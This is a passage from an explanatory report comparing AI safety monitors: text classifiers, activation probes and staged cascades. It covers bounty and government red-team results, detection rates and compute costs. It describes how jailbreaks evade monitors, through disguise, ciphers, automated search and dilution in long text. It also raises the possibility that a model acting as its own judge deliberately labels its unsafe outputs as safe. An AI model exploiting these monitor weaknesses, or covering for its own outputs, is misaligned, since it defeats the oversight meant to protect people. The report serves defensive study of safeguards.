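| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 |
| Two-stage version | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 |
| Production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 |

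Four of the 13 attacks on the older design worked on all eight questions, and so did one of the two attacks on the exchange classifier. No attack on the production system worked on all eight. That system also uses an activation probe, so its result can't be credited to text classifiers alone.

### What the vulnerability counts can show

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that exchange classifiers are substantially more robust, because the vulnerability rate fell by more than half. That conclusion rests on two events. The exchange classifier received 226,000 of the 921,000 queries sent to the first two designs, or 24.5%. If the designs were equally robust, each of the 15 vulnerabilities would have had a 24.5% chance of turning up in the exchange classifier. The chance that it would have two or fewer is

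P(X ≤ 2) = Σₖ₌₀² C(15, k) × 0.245ᵏ × 0.755¹⁵⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.25

A gap this large would therefore appear about a quarter of the time without any real improvement.

Pooling the three newer systems gives somewhat better evidence. They received 59% of the queries but had 8 of the 21 vulnerabilities, and a share that low would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The counts are too small to rank the newer systems against each other. Even if the production system and the two-stage version were equally robust, the production system would have at most one of their combined six vulnerabilities about half the time.

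These calculations assume that vulnerabilities are independent, but one red-teamer may find a weakness and report several variations on it. They also assume that every query takes the same effort, which is doubtful because Anthropic stopped charging bounty queries against a credit balance for the last two systems. Red-teamers could then send more queries per idea, which would lower the vulnerability rate even if the system were no stronger.

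Anthropic also changed its rewards, raising the maximum to $35,000 and paying more for universal attacks and less for those that answered fewer questions. A red-teamer with an attack that worked on six questions had less reason to report it, although it would have counted as high-risk. Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions and gave red-teamers the old ones, with their grading checklists, to practise on, which helped the attackers. It is hard to say whether these changes together raised or lowered the counts.

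The guarded model also differed. Cunningham and colleagues don't expect this to matter much, because the first study found that robustness depended mainly on the classifiers. That is plausible, but a more capable model may follow disguised requests that an older one would misunderstand, which would make the newer classifiers' task harder.

A more serious limitation is that the bounty's results depend on who took part and under what terms. No participant found a jailbreak that made the two-stage version answer every question in detail similar to an unguarded model's. Experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, using substantial effort and automated tools.

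The drop in refusals of ordinary traffic is stronger evidence of progress. The 2025 prototype refused 44% of this traffic, while each of the four later designs refused less than 0.1%. Even if the newer classifiers are no more robust than the older ones, a company can leave them on without refusing much ordinary traffic.

### Hours needed per discovery

The time red-teamers needed also suggests an improvement. The four universal jailbreaks for the older design took an average of 27 hours each, by the red-teamers' estimates, and the one for the exchange classifier took 100 hours. The five high-risk vulnerabilities in the two-stage version took an average of 33 hours each, and the one in the production system took 30 hours.

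The 100 hours are one person's work. These averages include only successful red-teamers, so they leave out everyone who worked longer and found nothing. On the production system, red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours in total for one high-risk vulnerability, while its finder reported spending 30 hours.

Cunningham and colleagues also report that the production system had the longest minimum discovery time. This comparison favours systems with few vulnerabilities, because the quickest of 13 discoveries will usually be quicker than a single discovery, even if all are equally hard. The comparison also shows that the exchange classifier's other vulnerability took less than 30 hours to find.

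Some weaknesses were outside the classifiers. In the first bounty, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the researchers traced it to a fault in the surrounding software, which kept sending up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer. The later work also found bugs that could act as jailbreaks. A provider therefore has to test the whole deployed system.

### Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute

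The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) attacks companies' models with the companies' agreement. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its researchers have found a universal jailbreak for every system they have tested. In tests on biological misuse, an expert jailbroke one model in 10 minutes using an attack that was already public, while a model released six months later took an expert more than seven hours and required a new attack.

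In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies called this time a "pretty rough metric" (Davies, 2025). It depends on the expert's skill and on which attacks are already known. Companies also improved the models' own safety training, so the increase can't be attributed to classifiers alone.

Comparing kinds of harm within one model is more informative about added safeguards, because the model's general intelligence can't explain the difference. Davies reported that his team needed about five hours to get one model to help with biological misuse, but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. He attributes the gap to companies' investment in protecting a narrow set of topics through separate classifiers and extra training. A classifier built for biological weapons may do nothing to stop a request for help with fraud.

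More capable models aren't necessarily safer. In a public competition that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, scores on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. AISI warns that a more capable model may be easier to attack if it understands a language or code that a weaker monitor doesn't. Even an exchange classifier with access to the whole conversation could fail this way.

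AISI's results prove that universal jailbreaks exist, but they don't show how often ordinary criminals would find them. If nobody finds one in a bounty, that doesn't rule out their existence. AISI notes that a model's compliance is an imperfect guide to danger, because the answer may be wrong or too hard for a novice to use.

### Results in the 2026 system cards

OpenAI's monitors use a fast classifier to detect the topic, then a reasoning judge similar to gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI reports in its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 that expert red-teamers got past the model's own refusals on biology, but that the judge identified the high-priority jailbreaks. This is direct evidence that a text-level monitor can catch attacks that the model itself fails to refuse. OpenAI also used the findings to check its safeguards before launch, so the final system's success in blocking those attacks is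 weak evidence of how it would handle new ones.

AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity query OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

The July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in each of several more rounds of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each one, and AISI expects further testing to find similar attacks. AISI had much more help than a real attacker would, because it could read the judge's reasoning and the exact policy and see the classifiers' verdicts in real time. The largest GPT-5.6 model also has monitors that read its activations, so these results don't isolate the performance of the text-level safeguards.

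OpenAI's tests suggest that cyber requests are harder to monitor than biological ones. On difficult cases checked by specialists, the full monitoring system for GPT-5.6 detected 94.8% of high-risk biology conversations and 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity conversations. In cybersecurity, requests for attack and defence often look alike, and OpenAI deliberately permits much defensive work.

Outside testers can show which companies' safeguards are stronger by testing their models under the same conditions. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four leading models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The cost varied more than a hundredfold between models. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000.

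That result is compatible with AISI's success against GPT-5.6, because AISI had inside information and tested versions that OpenAI was still fixing. But $14,000 is less than Anthropic's first bounty program offered for a single report. A test capped at that amount is useful for judging whether casual misusers will get through, and much less useful for judging whether a well-funded criminal group will.

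### How useful is a model after a jailbreak?

Disguising a request to get past a classifier can make the model's answers worse, because the model has to work around the disguise while solving the problem. Cunningham and colleagues measured this effect on difficult science questions, using two attacks on the older design. Claude Opus 4 answered 74% correctly without an attack, 49% under one attack and 32% under the other. When accuracy falls this much, a classifier protects people even if it fails to flag the conversation.

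Attackers can avoid most of the loss in performance, however. OpenAI used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on A100 processors to search for universal jailbreaks against GPT-5.6. With the monitors' blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks under the best jailbreak, compared with 83.6% without a jailbreak. With blocking on, the attack succeeded on 10% of the tasks, and on none after OpenAI adjusted the safeguards against it. The monitors provided nearly all of the protection in this case.

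In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that the technique got 92 to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts past Anthropic's deployed exchange classifier, while reducing the capability of each of three Claude models by less than 5%. Providers therefore can't assume that an attack that evades a strong classifier will leave the model too impaired to be dangerous.

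## How do text monitors compare with monitors that read the model's internal activations?

A text monitor must interpret a conversation from the words alone, although the guarded model has already done much of the necessary processing to produce its answer. An activation probe reuses that processing by reading the model's internal activations. In published comparisons, probes usually perform about as well as small or medium-sized text monitors and add almost no computation, but the best large text monitors still tend to detect more harmful conversations.

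### From activations to a score

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers, the token's activations. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers, and each list has 8,192 numbers. A linear probe on one layer multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

zₜ = w·aₜ + b

pₜ = σ(zₜ)

Here aₜ is the list of activations for token t, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and the sigmoid function σ turns the sum into a probability. The classification head of a finetuned classifier uses the same formula, but finetuning usually changes the whole model underneath the head. Training a probe changes only w and b, so the probe can't affect the guarded model's answers.

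The formula gives one score per token, so a monitor must combine these into a single score for the conversation. This step is called pooling, and researchers have tried several ways to do it.

| Pooling method | Score for a conversation of S tokens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (1/S) Σₜ zₜ | A short harmful passage has little effect in a long text |
| Maximum | max zₜ | One misjudged word can trigger a flag |
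| Maximum of rolling means | Highest average over any T neighbouring tokens | Someone has to choose T |
| Attention-weighted | Σₜ αₜ(v·aₜ), with αₜ = exp(q·aₜ) / Σₛ exp(q·aₛ) | Very long harmless text can outweigh the harmful part |

Suppose a monitor scores each token in a 1,000-token conversation. Twenty tokens are from a request for help laundering money and score 5 each, while the other 980 are about a holiday and score −2 each. The mean score is −1.86, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of 0.13, so the monitor would probably miss the request. The maximum score is 5, which gives a probability of 0.99, but it would also be 5 if the only high-scoring token were "emergency" in a harmless remark about an emergency exit. Averaging over ten neighbouring tokens distinguishes the two cases, because the money-laundering passage still scores 5 while the single word scores (5 − 9 × 2) /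 10 = −1.3.

An attention-weighted probe learns one list of numbers, v, to score each token and another, q, to weight those scores. If each of the 20 harmful tokens gets 55 times the weight of a harmless one, the pooled score is 1.7 and the probability is 0.85. In a text of 100,000 tokens, the same passage with the same weights would give a score of −1.9 and a probability of 0.13.

A probe can also give too much weight to the wrong words in a short text. In an example from McKenzie and colleagues, "jammer" had a high score, but their probe gave more weight to "research" and "purposes" and classified the request as low-stakes.

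### Why a probe costs so little

The guarded model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds only its own arithmetic. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that their attention-weighted probe needs about 16,000 operations per token, compared with 16 billion for a text monitor with 8 billion parameters, which is the basis for their claim that a probe uses about a million times less compute. The ratio is about 120,000 for a monitor with 1 billion parameters and 8.5 million for one with 70 billion. The paper seems to count operations differently for probes and language models, which could change these ratios by a factor of two.

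Other probes save less computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe reading every layer of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

For a provider, the difference between 21,000 and a million hardly matters because the probe's cost is close to zero either way, so the saving depends on what the text monitor would have cost. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues report in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to check Claude 3.5 Sonnet's traffic adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. A probe would save nearly all of that added cost.

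A probe saves compute only if the guarded model is already running. McKenzie and colleagues' probe reads layer 31 of Llama 70B's 80 layers. Running the model up to that layer just to feed the probe would take about 54 billion operations per token, over three times as many as an 8-billion-parameter text monitor needs.

### Probes for high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on about 8,000 texts written by GPT-4o. When they asked GPT-4o directly for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, it relied too much on particular words, so they first had it write pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes. In one pair, a teacher and her students find dead fish near a chemical plant that is illegally dumping waste, while another teacher's students lose interest in a compost project. GPT-4o then wrote a message for each situation, keeping the tone, language and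 approximate length the same. The compost teacher sounds as anxious as the people near the chemical plant, so a probe can't rely on anxiety as a sign of high stakes.

The researchers also removed texts in which a few words gave away the answer, but a classifier that only counted words still reached 89% accuracy on the training data. However, a similar classifier did far worse than the probes on conversations from other sources, so the probes had learned more than a list of alarming words.

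Those conversations came from six outside datasets. GPT-4o labelled them, and the researchers kept equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes items. To check the labels, they rated 20 items from each dataset themselves, with two people rating each.

| Dataset | Content | Test items | Raters agreed with GPT-4o | Raters agreed with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Chats that include harmful requests | 2,984 | 89% | 80% |
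| Aya Redteaming | Prompts meant to draw out harmful answers | 1,513 | 75% | 58% |
| ToolACE | Synthetic records of tool use | 734 | 87% | 79% |
| MT Samples | Medical reports | 604 | 93% | 85% |
| Mental Health | Social media posts | 540 | 92% | 85% |
| MTS Dialog | Conversations between doctors and patients | 86 | 84% | 78% |

The text monitors were six Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers prompted all six and measured how likely each model was to give each of two fixed answers. They also finetuned four of the smaller models on the same synthetic texts used to train the probes.

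The best type of probe had a mean AUROC of 0.916 across the six datasets, compared with over 0.99 on synthetic test data. It did better than every 1-billion-parameter monitor and about as well as those with 8 to 12 billion parameters, but worse than the finetuned Llama 8B and the prompted Gemma 27B and Llama 70B. Among the probes, attention-weighted, softmax-weighted and mean pooling worked best, probably because the stakes usually depend on the whole conversation. A probe that used only the last token did consistently poorly.

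The size of the gap between the probe and the best judge is uncertain because the paper gives two AUROC figures for prompted Llama 70B, which differ by 0.04. The paper also gives two values for prompted Llama 8B, 0.877 and 0.916, while a probe on that model scored 0.887. The probe therefore did better than prompting on the smaller model only if the lower value is right.

AUROC also overstates how well the probes would work for automatic blocking. Prompted Llama 8B had a lower AUROC than the best probe in the main comparison, but it caught more high-stakes cases at a 1% false positive rate. At that rate, the best text monitor caught 55% of high-stakes cases and the best probe caught 43%. If 1% of real traffic were high-stakes, about 36% of the text monitor's flags and 30% of the probe's would be correct.

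### Are the high-stakes labels good enough?

GPT-4o wrote the training texts and labelled the test conversations, so a probe could score well by learning GPT-4o's criteria for high stakes. The finetuned classifiers had the same advantage, but the prompted judges had to apply their own criteria. The largest judges still did better than the probes, which makes their lead more convincing.

The manual check supports the labels on most of the datasets. Raters agreed with GPT-4o on 87% of items overall and with each other on 78%. If GPT-4o were always right and each rater independently mislabeled 13% of items, the raters would agree with each other on 77%, very close to the observed figure. If the raters shared an idea of high stakes that GPT-4o lacked, they would probably have agreed with each other more often. But the raters were the study's researchers, and they checked only 20 items per dataset.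 On Aya Redteaming, they agreed with each other only 58% of the time, little better than chance, so results on that dataset measure similarity to GPT-4o more than accuracy.

Balancing the datasets doesn't affect the two measures used here, but removing ambiguous conversations probably does. GPT-4o rated the stakes of each conversation from 1 to 10, and the researchers discarded those rated 4 to 7. As with other cleaned test sets, both probes and text monitors would probably do worse on real traffic.

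Probes also share some of the text classifiers' faults. When the researchers wrote difficult cases by hand, their probe classified a question about carrying a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not when they removed the word "emergency". Phrases such as "responsible money laundering" could cause it to classify high-stakes text as low-stakes. The probes did worse than nearly all the text monitors on the Mental Health posts, where they wrongly flagged short remarks such as "What's the schedule?"

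### A few dozen local examples

The researchers then continued training the probes on conversations from the same sources as the test sets. Adding 32 examples improved the results, and with more, the probes outperformed prompted Llama 70B. The synthetic data still helped even with 256 real examples. A company could therefore start with synthetic training data and improve its probe by labelling a small sample of its own traffic.

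The researchers didn't finetune any text classifier on the additional conversations, so this result doesn't show that probes adapt better than text monitors. They did use some of the same data to choose among four prompts for the judges, but that is a much weaker form of adaptation. Probes may well need fewer examples, since they learned more efficiently than Llama 8B on small amounts of synthetic data. A fair comparison would give a finetuned text classifier the same 32 or 256 conversations. The researchers also couldn't finetune the 27- and 70-billion-parameter models for technical reasons, so the study doesn't include what might have been the strongest text monitors.

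### Anthropic's probes for dangerous biology and chemistry

In a 2025 Anthropic study, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared probes with text classifiers trained for the same task. They used models from the Claude 3 Sonnet family and about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for help with biological weapons. They tested the monitors on around 6,500 harmful prompts, including 2,500 red-team prompts that had produced a harmful answer, and on harmless prompts, many of them borderline.

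The performance metric was a version of AUROC that covers false positive rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale. The range from 0.1% to 1% therefore counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%, which suits a monitor that must keep false alarms rare.

| Monitor | Approximate extra computation | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-pooled probe | 0.1% | Worse than a text classifier costing 0.6% |
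| Probe with a moving average | 0.1% | Between text classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe after an added question | 3% | About the same as the moving-average probe |
| Guarded model with its last layer retrained | 4% | About the same as a text classifier costing 25% |

The percentages give each monitor's compute as a share of the compute needed to run the guarded model. The figures for the retrained layer and the two probes that use the least compute are illustrative, because Anthropic does not disclose the model's architecture.

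The moving average was a simple change that made a large difference. At each token, the monitor averages the new score with the previous running value, and it keeps the highest running value reached. The mean-pooled probe used the same weights but averaged over the whole prompt, so it could miss a harmful passage in a long one.

For the third monitor, the researchers added a question to the prompt asking whether it contained harmful biological information, then applied a probe to the last token. The question makes the model gather the relevant information in one place, but the model has to process the added text, so the extra compute for this probe is no longer negligible.

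The fourth monitor is a compromise between a probe and a separate classifier. It reuses the guarded model's computations up to the last layer, then runs a copy of that layer retrained to recognise harm. The chatbot still uses the original layer to write its answers, so the retraining doesn't affect them. Retraining up to 16 layers gave no clear improvement over retraining one.

The text classifiers could have been stronger. Anthropic trained each on data in proportion to its size, but a provider planning to run a small classifier on all its traffic would have reason to train it for longer. The red-teamers had also attacked other classifiers on other models, without access to any of the monitors in the study. The results therefore show how well the monitors recognised those attacks, but not how well a probe would withstand someone trying to evade it.

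### The test on red-team exchanges

In 2026, Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with two text classifiers, this time using both prompts and responses. The larger classifier was finetuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the other, also finetuned, was about a third of its size. The test set contained about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers set the thresholds so that each of the three monitors refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

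The probe missed fewer attacks than the smaller classifier and nearly matched the one based on Haiku. With activations from every layer, it missed about 1.4% of attacks. It consistently did worse with fewer layers.

The probe had to produce a running verdict while the model wrote its answer, which makes training difficult. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but an exchange that ends with instructions for a weapon may begin with an ordinary greeting. Ordinary training would push the probe to treat the greeting as partly harmful. To avoid this, the researchers averaged scores over 16 neighbouring tokens and weighted the loss at each position:

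weight at t = exp(z̄ₜ / τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ / τ)

Here z̄ₜ is the averaged score, and τ controls how strongly training concentrates on the highest scores. Positions with low scores have almost no weight, so the probe can treat the greeting as harmless without a penalty. In a harmless exchange, a confident mistake has a high weight, which is appropriate because a single flag would cut off the answer. Averaging and weighting each improved the probe on their own, and using both worked best.

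The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did. All three had the same refusal rate on WildChat, so a provider that checked only general conversation would miss this difference. Chemistry students and biologists would get false alarms much more often than the average user.

The probe learned from probabilities assigned by a text classifier, a finetuned version of Claude Sonnet 4, instead of simple harmful and harmless labels. The researchers report similar performance with ordinary labels, so the classifier wasn't essential to the result.

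### Google's probes for Gemini

Long prompts are a harder test of pooling. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most probes only on short prompts, then tested them on prompts that included harmful requests hidden among up to about a million tokens of code.

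The table shows error rates for three prompted Gemini models and five probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The last column combines errors on nine test sets and gives by far the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic.

| Monitor | Ordinary prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
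| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 14.1% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 0.2% | 6.7% | 13.4% | 20.9% | 2.21% |
| Probe designed by AlphaEvolve | 0.1% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 4.8% | 32.1% | 2.53% |
| Attention probe with rolling windows | 0.7% | 1.2% | 6.7% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
| Ordinary attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.1% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 3.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 0.2% | 25.5% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 3.71% |
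| Mean-pooled linear probe | 1.1% | 0.5% | 11.4% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe with a moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 16.8% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 8.63% |

The ordinary attention probe missed 88% of long attacks because the harmless code outweighed the harmful request. Taking a maximum fixes this but can cause false alarms on long harmless text. The moving-average probe, which had worked well for Anthropic, wrongly flagged 14% of long harmless prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

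The best designs balance these problems. The rolling-window probe computes an attention-weighted average over each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average. AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score well, tried about 2,500 designs and found one that worked about as well as the rolling-window probe. Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem, but made training 22 times as expensive.

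Kramár and colleagues write that one of their probes outperforms all the language models, but in their table, Gemini Flash and Pro both have a lower combined error than every probe. They state that this error gives missed attacks a weight of 5, although the published totals fit a weight of 2. With a weight of 5, Flash would still have the lowest error, but two of the probes would overtake Pro. The uncertainty in these figures is large, so the evidence supports a rough tie between the best probes and the larger Gemini models, with a clear advantage for the probes over Flash Lite.

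The combined error doesn't show differences between the monitors that matter to a buyer. Flash and Pro missed fewer multi-turn attacks than the two best probes, but this may be because the probes' training data included only 41 such attacks, not because probes are generally weaker. Flash flagged more harmless security questions than the probes did. Training data may explain this too, since the probes were trained on similar questions labelled by security experts, while the prompted models had only instructions.

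Google has used these findings to deploy probes in public versions of Gemini, and Anthropic uses a probe in its production system. The technique is therefore practical at large scale, at least for a company that controls its own models.

### When a probe beats asking the same model

A provider could also show the conversation to a second copy of the guarded model and ask whether the conversation is harmful. Tillman and Mossing (2025) at OpenAI compared this approach with probes on GPT-4o in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*. They used film reviews, answers to factual questions, and passages that experts had labelled for harassment and violence.

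Asking GPT-4o directly worked well without any labelled examples, but probes did better when given enough of them, most clearly at detecting false answers. The approach that needed the fewest examples combined the two methods by putting a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" after the text, then applying a probe to the last token instead of using the model's yes or no. This requires running GPT-4o again on the whole passage, which uses up most of the compute that a probe saves.

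These results seem more favourable to probes than those of McKenzie and colleagues, whose largest prompted model initially outperformed the probes. The main difference is probably the training data. Tillman and Mossing trained and tested on examples from the same sources, and McKenzie and colleagues' probes also overtook prompting once they were trained on real examples from the test sources. McKenzie and colleagues also put more effort into choosing the judges' prompts.

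Giving a language-model judge a few labelled examples won't necessarily make it perform as well as an activation monitor. Tillman and Mossing put up to 32 examples in GPT-4o's prompt and found no benefit, and its performance on harassment and violence tended to get worse as they added more. But they didn't let GPT-4o reason before answering, which might have helped.

They also didn't finetune a text classifier for the comparison, but they mention that a much smaller moderation model, finetuned on a larger and different dataset, matched or slightly exceeded their best methods on harassment and violence. The observation is informal, but it suggests that a provider with plenty of labelled text could get the same accuracy without access to activations.

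### Do activations reveal harm that the text hides?

None of these studies shows a probe detecting a harmful conversation that a capable text monitor couldn't have recognised. Most couldn't have shown this, because their labels came from people or models reading the text. McKenzie and colleagues, for example, would have counted a probe's flag as a false positive if GPT-4o had judged the conversation harmless, even if the guarded model's activations had indicated danger. They leave the question of whether some dangers are visible only in activations to future research.

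A model's activations can contain the results of work that a weaker text monitor couldn't do, such as decoding a cipher. They can't contain facts about a user that are missing from the text, since the model computes them from that text. Kramár and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Youstra and colleagues, which found that probes defend better than language models against attacks that use ciphers. Such attacks are the most promising case for probes, because a model that usefully answers a coded request must have understood it in some form. A text monitor that can read the same cipher might do just as well.

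The test of factual answers is the closest thing to direct evidence in these studies. A probe on GPT-4o's activations predicted whether its answers were true much better than GPT-4o did when asked, and the labels came from an answer key. But Tillman and Mossing kept only questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly all five times or wrongly all five times, so the probe could have learned to recognise the kinds of question GPT-4o gets wrong without detecting anything about a particular answer. False answers to trivia questions are also quite different from harmful conversations.

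Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores correlated less with those of a text classifier than the scores of two text classifiers did with each other. They suggest that the probe uses different signals, which is a reason to combine it with a text classifier. Those signals may still be present in the text, because the probe (a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4) and the text classifier (a finetuned Haiku) also differ in size, design and training, and any of these could make them disagree.

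### Choosing between a probe and a text monitor

A company that pays a supplier for its chatbot usually can't use a probe on the model's activations, but it can use a text monitor and keep using that monitor after changing suppliers. A probe works only on the model it was trained on, so a provider that replaces the model has to collect new activations and retrain the probe.

Separate text monitors are also easier to improve. A provider that finds its classifier too weak can replace it with a larger one without changing the chatbot. A probe's accuracy depends partly on the model it monitors. In McKenzie and colleagues' tests, moving from Llama 70B to Llama 8B lowered the probe's mean AUROC from 0.916 to 0.887, so a company with a small chatbot might get better results from a larger text monitor.

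A prompted judge can apply a new written rule immediately, while a probe has to be replaced with one trained on newly labeled examples. The judge also gives reasons, which are sometimes inaccurate but which a human reviewer or a user appealing a ban can check. A probe gives a score without reasons. An attention-weighted probe can also show which words contributed most to the score, but a high weight on "launder" doesn't show which rule the user broke.

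Probes have the advantage when a provider runs its own model and needs to check every token. Their scores are available as the model writes, whereas a separate classifier has to process each new piece of text after the model produces it. A probe that adds no question to the text may also be safer if the guarded model is untrustworthy. Tillman and Mossing point out that a judge built from the same model might deliberately label its own unsafe outputs as safe, and that the monitoring question could trigger this behaviour.

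Attackers can evade probes too, although McKenzie and colleagues note that targeted attacks on them often require access to the model's internals.

A company that runs an open-weight model such as Llama can train a probe with little computation. Training took McKenzie and colleagues at most two hours on a single processor, once they had collected labels and activations. The company could then compare the probe with a text monitor on its own conversations, including harmless technical questions and its longest chats, where the published probes made some of their worst mistakes.

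## What is gained by running cheap and expensive monitors in stages?

A provider that can read its model's activations can combine a probe and a text monitor in a cascade, running the probe on every conversation and escalating only some of them to the text monitor. The main benefit is that this saves computation. Anthropic's current design needs about a fortieth of the computation of the single text classifier it replaced. Cascades can also improve accuracy, but their first stage is a weak point.

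### The cost formula

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues calculate the cost of a two-stage cascade as

cost = c₁ + f × c₂

Here c₁ is the cost of running the first stage on a conversation, c₂ is the cost of running the second, and f is the share of harmless conversations that the first stage escalates. f leaves out harmful conversations because they are too rare in real traffic to affect the total cost.

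The 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues describes two cascades. The earlier one, which they call the two-stage system, uses two text classifiers. The larger is a finetuned Claude Haiku 4.5, and the smaller costs about a third as much to run. The smaller one reads everything and escalates about 10%. If running the larger classifier on all traffic costs 1, the cascade costs

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

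The first stage accounts for 77% of that. Halving the cost of the second stage would lower the total only to 0.38, and escalating nothing to it would still leave the total at 0.33, so the provider needs a cheaper first stage to save much more.

The later cascade, the production system, therefore starts with a probe, which costs almost nothing. It escalates 5.5% of traffic, so the cost is

0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055

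or about an eighth of the cost of the two-stage system. The table compares both cascades with the two single-stage designs that came before them.

| System | Share escalated | Computation (oldest design = 100) | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | none | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | none | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | about 10% | 27.8 | 0.036% |
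| Production system | 5.5% | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The two-stage system is 5.4 times cheaper than the exchange classifier, and the production system is about 40 times cheaper. Staging accounts for only part of these savings, because both cascades also use a newer model and more efficient software. The table's figures imply that the new Haiku classifier would cost about 64 if it read everything, which is 2.3 times cheaper than the exchange classifier. Staging then cut the cost by a further factor of 2.3 in the two-stage system and about 18 in the production system. According to the paper's text, the updated classifier gave a threefold saving, which would make staging's contribution somewhat smaller.

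In Anthropic's first study of these classifiers, running them added about 23% to the compute needed to run the guarded model. If that also holds for the oldest design in the table, the production system adds about 0.8%. This estimate is rough because the guarded models differ.

The formula also assumes that escalated conversations are of average length. If they are twice as long, perhaps because technical discussions run longer, then escalating 5.5% of conversations means rereading about 11% of the text, and the second stage costs twice the formula's estimate.

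A company that rents its chatbot can build a cascade from text monitors alone. At the prices Waibl and colleagues measured, checking every request with Qwen3Guard in large batches and sending 10% on to GPT-5.2 would cost about $0.05 per 1,000 requests, compared with $0.49 for sending them all to GPT-5.2.

### What staging does to accuracy

If the second stage has the final say, the cascade flags a conversation only when both monitors do:

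P(cascade flags) = P(first flags) × P(second flags | first flags)

This applies to both harmful and harmless conversations, so a cascade usually detects fewer harmful conversations but also raises fewer false alarms. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often the two monitors make the same mistakes.

In the earlier example of a million conversations, 1,000 are harmful, and suppose the second stage alone would catch 900 of them and raise 9,990 false alarms. Suppose also that the first stage escalates 95% of harmful conversations and 10% of harmless ones. If the two monitors' mistakes are unrelated, the cascade catches 855 harmful conversations and raises only 999 false alarms. Precision rises from 8% to 46%, and the provider can lower the second stage's threshold to recover some of the lost detections. But if both monitors tend to flag the same harmless conversations, the first stage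 will escalate nearly all of the 9,990, and the cascade will save money but barely reduce false alarms.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues saw a small improvement of the first kind when they put a cheaper monitor in front of a finetuned model as large as the guarded model. For part of the range of thresholds, the two stages together did better than the finetuned model alone. They attribute this to uncorrelated errors, since the first stage removed many more false positives than true positives. They also warn that the improvement may not hold against attackers, who can look for prompts that the first stage reliably misses.

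Their best first stages were the probe with a moving average and the guarded model with its last layer retrained. Either one cut the system's compute more than tenfold without a significant loss in performance. The probe was better when the budget was below 5% of the large classifier's compute, because the retrained layer uses about 4.25% and leaves enough to escalate less than 1% of conversations, whereas the probe uses 0.1% and leaves enough to escalate nearly 5%.

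### Escalating what is suspicious or what is uncertain

Anthropic's cascades escalate the conversations with the highest scores. McKenzie and colleagues instead escalate those whose classification by the probe is least certain. They rank all conversations by probe score and send the k% closest to the median to a text monitor. For k = 10, these are the conversations between the 45th and 55th percentiles. Escalated conversations get the average of the two monitors' scores, and the rest keep their probe scores. The researchers used the median instead of a score of 0.5 because the probe was poorly calibrated.

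The two rules suit different purposes. Escalating uncertain cases is an efficient way to improve a ranking, because a second check is most likely to reorder conversations that the probe can barely separate. But the conversations with the highest scores are never rechecked, so if the probe gives a harmless question a very high score because it contains the word "emergency", the mistake isn't corrected. Anthropic's rule gives every conversation that might be blocked a second check, which matters more when a flag stops the user from getting an answer.

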